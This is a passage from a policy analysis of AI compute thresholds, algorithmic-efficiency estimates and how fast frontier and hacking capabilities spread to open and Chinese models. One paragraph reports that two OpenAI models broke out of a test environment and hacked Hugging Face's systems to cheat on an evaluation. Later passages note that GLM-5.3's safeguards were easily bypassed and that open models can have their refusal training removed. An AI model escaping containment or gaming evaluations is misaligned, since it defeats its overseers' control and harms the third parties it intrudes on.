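But these dates only concern the size of training runs. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026, so the state thresholds are already too high to cover them. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if one of its models exceeded the threshold, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover its smaller models. Better algorithms let more models advance the frontier with less compute than the threshold, and a revenue test does not extend the per-model duties to them.

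### How regulators can update a threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without reopening the whole Act. It does so by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models.

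The Commission has been slow to use this power. In January 2025, France asked for a new threshold by August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher figure to spare local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

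Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would sharply reduce the number of covered models, but it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026. A threshold that is too low relative to the largest training runs may still be about right for identifying capable models.

The Commission can also make exceptions to the threshold for individual models. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It bases this decision on a separate list of criteria, which includes benchmark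 results and the number of business users.

Designation is the Act's main protection against dangerous models trained with little compute. But the Commission planned to postpone work on the systemic-risk criteria in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

California has a weaker mechanism. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature has to pass any change.

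### Are thresholds a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. They want regulators to use thresholds to identify models that might be risky and to make the developers of those models study the risks. A threshold may also trigger precautions, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. The safeguards a model needs in the long run should depend on tests of what it can do. These tests require a trained model, so they come too late to serve as the first filter. Counting users requires waiting even longer, until after release.

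Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2024 paper that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for thresholds to work well. She expected fixed thresholds to become obsolete soon and preferred ones that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also criticizes the Act's use of a threshold based on a single quantity. CERRE considers this a significant departure from the Act's original approach, which was to regulate AI systems by their use, whatever the technology.

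Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the intended function of thresholds and describes the existing laws inaccurately. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. Their reply answers the objection that thresholds are a bad way to choose safeguards. It is less convincing about models below the threshold, because a first filter has to send dangerous models on for further testing, and later tests can't catch the ones it misses.

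Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, made a different objection in his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He compared compute thresholds with banking rules that depend on a bank's size. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to cross the line despite the rules. AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason. As an example of the possible savings, he cited a model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

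Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts compute will usually get a weaker and therefore less risky model. That is reasonable for models built at the same time with similar methods. But Ball's point is about methods that improve from year to year, and the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP fit his prediction better. The law probably had little to do with keeping those models below 10^26 FLOP, though. A training run of that size cost about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so developers already had reason enough to use less compute.

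Ball also thought that regulators would face a bad choice. If they kept raising the threshold, the law would cover only the largest companies, which he believed already took safety seriously, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities. If they left it at 10^26 FLOP, it would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. That had not happened by late 2026. A law that covered only the largest companies would still be useful, because their safety record is less reassuring than it was when he wrote. According to Stan, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

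Ball would still allow reporting requirements for the largest training runs, so his position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than the title of his essay suggests. They disagree mostly about what else should follow when a model crosses the threshold. A short notification takes a developer little work, so lawmakers can set a low threshold for it and leave that threshold unchanged for years, even if it comes to cover hundreds of models. Expensive duties such as outside testing and strong security need a threshold that regulators adjust more often, or a second stage that quickly exempts harmless models.

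## How much does algorithmic efficiency change the estimate?

A forecast built on the growth of training compute alone leaves out gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, the waiting time becomes

t = ln F / (ln g + ln a)

where F is how many times today's compute the capability would need with today's methods. With 5-fold growth in compute and an F of 100, the wait falls from 2.9 years to 1.7 if a is 3, and to 1.2 if a is 10. Published estimates of a range from about 1.6 to 60. They differ so widely partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things.

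### How researchers measure efficiency

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to choose a benchmark score and track the smallest training run that has reached it. If the first model to reach the score took 10^25 FLOP and a model released a year later took 10^24, efficiency rose tenfold that year.

This method requires reliable compute figures and enough models at each score, but no theory of how compute turns into capability. Usually only a handful of models define the trend, so one model trained with unusually high or low compute for its score can change the result drastically. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would rise more than 200-million-fold (5^12) in a year. xAI probably used more compute on Grok 4 than it needed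 to.

The method can also overstate savings in three other ways. Developers tune newer models to popular benchmarks. Newer models often use more compute to answer each question, which moves some of the computation from training to use. And when a developer trains a small model on a bigger model's answers, researchers usually count only the small model's compute.

The other method is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection, the Penn Treebank. Their equation amounts to

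loss = A / (N × e^(ny))^α + B / (D × e^(dy))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and y is the number of years since a reference date. n and d are the rates at which developers learn to get more out of each parameter and each word. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at the rate n + d.

A single odd model matters less here, but the answer depends on the equation having the right form. The equation assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, which is clearly false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and estimated that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Even among models from one company, those at the 90th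 percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Parker Whitfill has argued that ignoring such differences could bias the estimated rate up or down, and Ho concedes that true progress may have been as much as nine times slower.

The equation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Developers enlarged their runs and improved their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed.

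### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means efficiency improved a little under 3-fold a year. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, so it is best treated as a description of past progress.

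Extending the trend over nine years implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large in their data, and they warned against taking the extrapolation at face value.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated much higher rates for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates to track the smallest training run that reached each of several scores on an index averaging ten benchmarks. The median rate across the scores was 16-fold a year. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was about 60-fold a year.

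One score, at which the required compute apparently fell 30,000-fold a year, raises the average a lot. Leaving out Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two models that critics considered wasteful, lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold, so the median looks like the safer number. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

In February 2026, Ho reviewed the published estimates and arrived at a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the 2024 figure, this includes post-training. He called the evidence shoddy and said his number might change from one day to the next. But he thought several-fold progress was well supported, partly because simple comparisons give similar answers. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on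 MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That improvement works out at 2- to 5-fold a year, based on how scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models.

Agreement between estimates can be a coincidence, though. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 3- or 4-fold a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Two are about training and the third is about the cost of running a model, so they don't confirm one another.

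### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues had warned that some methods might save little compute in small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers swap one component of a modern model for an older or simpler version, retrain the model, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They used a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Moving one normalisation step earlier in each layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a better optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and most other changes reduced it by a factor of less than 1.5.

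The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they should have come to 21.7-fold, including the switch from the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced after 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates for changes the team didn't test, such as better data, the total stayed below 100-fold.

Much more of the gain appeared when they compared Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. For each design they fitted the curve

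loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. Solving for the compute that each design needs to reach the same loss shows that the Transformer's saving is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. It roughly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. In the experiments the saving was 7.9-fold at a loss that small runs could reach and 29-fold at a lower loss. Extrapolating to a typical notable model of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, gives 352-fold for an early version of the Transformer.

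Another change also saved more compute at larger scales. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of their extra compute for bigger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this cut the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 sizes. The other improvements they counted cut it by a factor of 2.6. Combined with the Transformer's saving, the total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of that total.

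The total depends heavily on how the curves are extrapolated. In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, or 2.23-fold a year. The LSTM experiments in the first version stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so extending the curves to 2023 sizes meant extrapolating across five orders of magnitude or more. If the gap between the exponents is up to 25% wider or narrower, the current total could be anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. Without fixing them there, the range is 17-fold to over 2 million-fold. The two big changes still make up most of the gain in every variant, so the experiments are much better evidence that gains depend on scale than for any yearly rate.

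The apparent speed of progress also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each word. Compared with LSTMs, the developer's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the efficiency gain stays at twofold. A forecaster who extended the LSTM comparison would predict steady gains even though nobody was inventing new methods.

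They may have understated how much depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies of the mixture-of-experts design. One put its compute saving at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving kept growing with compute.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a rough check on progress at a fixed scale. Programmers compete to train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The data and the model size stay almost the same. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach calculates a gain of 1.61-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Some of the winning tricks probably don't work on bigger models, so even this figure may overstate generally useful progress.

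### How much of the gain is better data?

The designs of language models have changed too little to explain very fast gains in algorithmic efficiency. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between the two models, yet their networks are fairly similar.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress came from data, though he sees new algorithms starting to contribute more. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully and generate synthetic text for the tasks they want a model to do well. They also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability and needed about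 3% of its training compute. Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the small model, but someone has to train the large one first.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by combining published model recipes and public text collections from several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate gains.

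The result may not hold for frontier models. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements in model design made large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a test on small models doesn't measure that benefit.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one benchmark with about a tenth as much training text, but Gundlach doubts that the text itself improved that much. OpenAI had probably gone over a small collection many times, while Karpathy used a large collection once. Gundlach guesses that better text, with the amount held equal, accounts for only a 2- to 4-fold saving, and that the rest came from using the text more sensibly. Adding all the data gains to the speedrun result gives an efficiency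 gain of about 2.2-fold a year.

It is hard to tell whether an improvement came from better data or better use of data, and regulators may not need to know. Who can copy the improvement matters more to them. A competitor can take a training technique from a published paper, but a costly private collection of expert-written tasks is harder to reproduce, unless the competitor can train on answers from a model trained on those tasks.

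### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's figures describe how quickly the compute needed to catch up to an existing capability falls. The date a new capability first appears depends instead on how much new methods improve the best models. Nobody can observe that improvement directly, because it would require knowing how well a very large model would have performed with older methods.

Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier. Followers know that the capability is possible, they can often train on the leading model's output, and the first developer may have wasted compute. Distillation in particular helps followers much more than leaders, because it trains a small model to do what an existing model can already do.

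Mertens and colleagues measured both kinds of progress with models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. Improvements shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, which implies a reduction of roughly 3.4-fold a year.

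The compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell faster. Among the big developers, it fell 50-fold in at most just over two years, or at least about 6-fold a year. When small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. But better methods contributed little at the frontier, where compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last.

The frontier result probably overstates compute's contribution. The best early model in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although the stronger GPT-4 was already out. The best late model was GPT-4.5, and the calculation assumes that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed around 4 × 10^27, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 took less, better methods must account for more of the improvement than the calculation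 implies.

The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP also suggest that methods play a larger role. Compared with Grok 4, they imply that algorithmic efficiency at the frontier rose more than 5-fold in about a year, though part of the difference may be because xAI used its compute less efficiently than Anthropic did.

Forecasting the arrival window requires the frontier rate. The 1,000-fold gain from better algorithms in Scharre's projection would take 6.3 years at 3-fold a year and three years at 10-fold. Scher's 60-fold rate is relevant instead to the diffusion window, which also depends on cost and access, and to how long a compute threshold keeps covering an existing capability.

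### How long a threshold keeps covering a capability

Suppose that training a model that can break into well-defended computer networks takes 10^26 FLOP today. Developers will soon be able to train such a model with slightly less compute than the 10^26 threshold set by California and New York. The compute required will stay above the EU's 10^25 threshold for 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, one year if it improves 10-fold, and seven months if it improves 60-fold. The table applies other estimates to the same case.

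| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach | Speedrun with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.61-fold | 4.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 2.1 years |
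| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, early 2026 | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI (median) | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI (weighted average) | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 7 months |

The shorter times are probably more relevant. Patel and Han worked with tiny models and Gundlach held the data fixed, whereas a developer trying to copy a known capability can combine better data, distillation and post-training. A regulator who assumed that efficiency improves 3-fold a year would probably keep the threshold too high for too long.

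To keep covering the capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency improves. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, each tenfold reduction in the threshold brings in about 15 more new models a year. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, the annual number of new models to supervise would rise by about 15 each year, on top of the increase of about nine from growing compute.

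Barnett warns that thresholds would eventually stop working, for instance if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100 running for a year at 30% of full speed performs about 10^22 FLOP. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^22 after 8.4 years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold a year, after four years at 10-fold, and after a little over two years at 60-fold.

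These dates for a single chip deserve much less confidence than the ones in the table, because they come from extending the trend over four tenfold reductions and assuming that modern methods work as well in small runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones. The LSTM experiments suggest the trend might fail because a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of hundreds in a large run may cut it by only a factor of a few in a small one.

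### What happens if compute growth stops?

If efficiency improves over time even without more compute, a halt in compute growth only delays new capabilities. A model that needs 100 times today's compute with today's methods could be trained with today's compute after 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or after two years if it improves 10-fold a year.

If the gains depend on scale, the delay could be much longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. At that limit, capabilities stagnate until developers get more compute.

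Forethought estimates how much less algorithmic efficiency would have improved if training runs had not grown. Using an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues, it finds a 21,400-fold gain with the compute developers actually had and a 155-fold gain with runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025, so with fixed runs efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Gundlach and colleagues spread the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which works out to 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

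A halt now would be different, because developers would be stuck at around 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^18. They would keep the full benefit of the Transformer at that size, and a new method that works best at large scale would help immediately. But they would no longer gain more from old inventions by scaling up. Progress would then depend on new inventions, and big ones have been rare. Apart from the Transformer, the changes Gundlach and colleagues counted had cut the compute needed by less than 10-fold in total by 2023.

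New methods might also be harder to find. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. Developers with a fixed amount of compute could run fewer large experiments. AI systems might speed up the search, but they would need compute for experiments too.

If better data explains most of the gain, progress could continue for as long as developers find or make useful data. Patel and Han note that filtering the same web pages must eventually stop helping, and they did not test how far synthetic data can replace those pages. Distillation would let followers keep catching up, but it would help them less as they approached the leading models.

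Capabilities recently kept improving even though, as Ho observed, training runs barely grew. This fits the data explanation better than the extreme case of scale dependence. But total compute was still growing. Developers were getting many more chips for experiments and for generating data, and they wouldn't get those extra chips if compute growth stopped altogether.

The difference matters for proposals to cap training runs. Forethought discusses a draft treaty that would limit runs to 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a cap would stay effective for longer and the controversial restrictions on research would be less necessary. This argument is more convincing for capabilities that no model has yet. Where a larger model already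 exists, developers under the cap could train smaller models on its output, so the cap would do less to stop its capabilities from spreading.

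## How soon do frontier capabilities become cheap and widely available?

When a developer trains a model with a new capability, at first only the developer and its chosen customers can use it. Others can get the capability later by training their own model, downloading a published one or stealing a copy. In 2026 researchers mostly found delays of months, whereas Scharre had projected two to three years for developers cut off from the best chips.

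### Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues divide developers into three groups. Large compute investors spend enough to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big companies that build AI into their products, spend heavily without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and hobbyists, can afford little compute. In the basic model, every budget stays constant, everyone has the same chips and algorithms, and developers can use only the models they train themselves.

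Cheaper training lets lagging developers afford existing capabilities (the access effect) and leading developers reach new ones (the performance effect). Suppose a model that can break into well-defended computer networks costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost of any fixed capability falls by a factor of four each year.

| Training budget | Can afford this model after | Cost today of what the budget will buy in five years |
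|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 years | $1 trillion |
| $100 million | 1.7 years | $100 billion |
| $1 million | 5 years | $1 billion |

In five years the developer with $1 million can train the model that only the leader can afford now. By then the leader is training something that would cost a trillion dollars today, so it is still ahead by a factor of a thousand. In general, a developer with 1/R of the leader's budget gets each capability

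ln R / ln c

years after the leader, where c is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If the leader also raises its budget, its lead grows, but the small developer can still afford the original model on the same date.

How much a lead in AI capability matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once models reach such a ceiling, a better model is hardly more useful, so followers catch up. In financial trading, a slight advantage can be worth a lot. Breaking into a badly defended network is probably closer to digit recognition, because an attacker who can already get in gains little from a stronger model.

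Capabilities may spread more slowly than the model predicts if leading developers keep their best methods secret. They may also spread faster, because once a developer publishes an AI model's parameters, also called its weights, anyone with suitable hardware has the capability at once, whatever it would cost them to train. Pilz and colleagues stress that nobody can undo such a release.

### How the 2024 projection has held up

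The 4-fold rate in the example comes from Scharre, who projected that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency would keep doubling every eight to nine months and hardware would keep improving. Over five years, the efficiency gains alone would cut the cost by a factor of 100 to 180, so hardware would have to cut it by a further factor of roughly 6 to 10. An older case is consistent with this projection, as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

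Costs have probably fallen faster since then. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, Ho's best guess, and chips do 49% more work per dollar each year, training costs fall 15-fold a year. A 1,000-fold drop then takes about two and a half years. If efficiency improves only 3-fold a year, it takes 4.6 years, close to Scharre's projection.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison of two actual models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 and took about 5.8 × 10^24. The scores are within each other's margins of error, so the compute needed for roughly this level fell about 11-fold in under six months. At Scharre's rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes 20 months. But Epoch AI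 rates its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and if Moonshot trained on other models' answers, its total leaves out the compute that went into those models.

Scharre also considered developers who can't buy new chips. He estimated that if US export controls stayed at the same technical level and were as effective as possible, using older chips would make training about ten times as expensive by 2027. These developers would still be only two to three years behind the frontier if they could use the latest algorithms.

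The leading Chinese developers have done much better than that, lagging by about three to eight months on general tests. The controls may have worked less well than he assumed, and algorithms seem to have improved faster. The frontier developers' own choices may also have helped. If their largest training runs barely grew after mid-2025, R in the formula was smaller than the earlier trend implied, and followers had less to catch up on.

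### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Closed models stay on the developer's computers, and customers use them over the internet. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. As a result, many measurements of the gap between open and closed models also measure the gap between China and the United States.

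Researchers usually ask how long ago a closed model first reached the score that the best open model has now. Epoch AI does this with the ECI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another combination of benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

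Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. CAISI has published both general and hacking results for the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*) and GLM-5.2 (CAISI (2026)). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results on a version of the ECI made up of cybersecurity tests.

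| Source | Models behind the closed frontier | Metric | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Raschka | Best open (Chinese), 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |
| Raschka | Best American open, 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Open, September 2026 | Time horizon | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
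| *How far behind are open models* | Open | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | CAISI's general score | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's general score | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's hacking tests | 4 months |
| AISI | Best open, mid-2026 | AISI's hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Best open, October 2026 | Cybersecurity ECI | 6–7 months |

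These numbers depend on small choices in the method. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better, which gives a lag of four months. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher. It also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind 29 days later, only because time had passed.

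It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. On the ECI, it widened slightly, from an average of about three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. On hacking, AISI found that open models were catching up. They were six to ten months behind through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026.

Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models. A regulator worried about unreleased models should therefore add an unknown amount of time to every number in the table.

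### Falling prices and smaller machines

Most people will never train a frontier model, so their access depends more directly on the price of using one than on the cost of training it. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year.

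Hacking has become cheaper too. AISI compared the cost of running pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28 at advertised prices. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

Anyone who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring has to run the model on their own or rented hardware. The strongest open models are too big for a home computer. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 550 gigabytes, many times the memory of a consumer graphics card. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on such a card match the frontier's benchmark performance within a year. Training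 a model on a single chip, as in Barnett's worry, is a much more distant prospect than running one.

### Does a lag in scores equal a lag in dangerous ability?

A follower can be close to the frontier in general but far behind on a particular dangerous capability, as Kimi K3 showed in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of web-design coding. But it was well behind the best models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages inside Chrome. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

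The reverse was true of GLM-5.2. CAISI found that its general abilities matched an American model six months older, but its hacking abilities matched one only four months older. A general index can therefore make a dangerous skill seem to spread earlier or later than it does.

Even within hacking, the lag depends on the test. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Fable 5, a model from June (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). But on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, it was six to seven months behind. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, so its CyberGym score probably overstates its hacking ability.

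Reliability matters too. AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern on a harder test. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026. Kimi K3 had also solved some by the summer, but closed models still succeeded much more consistently.

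A model that succeeds once in ten attempts may be good enough for a criminal who can retry cheaply. But in a real network, failed attempts can alert defenders, whereas AISI's simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Safeguards also affect what an attacker can use. A closed model's developer can monitor customers and ban them, but nobody can do this to people who run a downloaded model, and they can remove much of its training to refuse harmful requests. A weaker open model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but UK AISI and CAISI likewise found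 that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation already shortens the lags in the table to the extent that followers use it, but it may shorten them more for some capabilities than for others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the model's weak hacking results. This is plausible because closed models are supposed to refuse requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about ordinary programming.

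If that is right, refusals and restricted access give some protection against distillation. But they don't stop a follower from developing the skill independently, as Z.ai did by letting GLM-5.3 practise in controlled environments.

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would get all its capabilities immediately, possibly before the developer had released it. The measured lags would not reflect this, since they are based on models that researchers can test. A government that stole a model and kept it secret would shorten the delay only for itself, and it would still need the hardware to run the model. If the copy leaked onto the internet, the delay would end for everyone with enough chips to run it.

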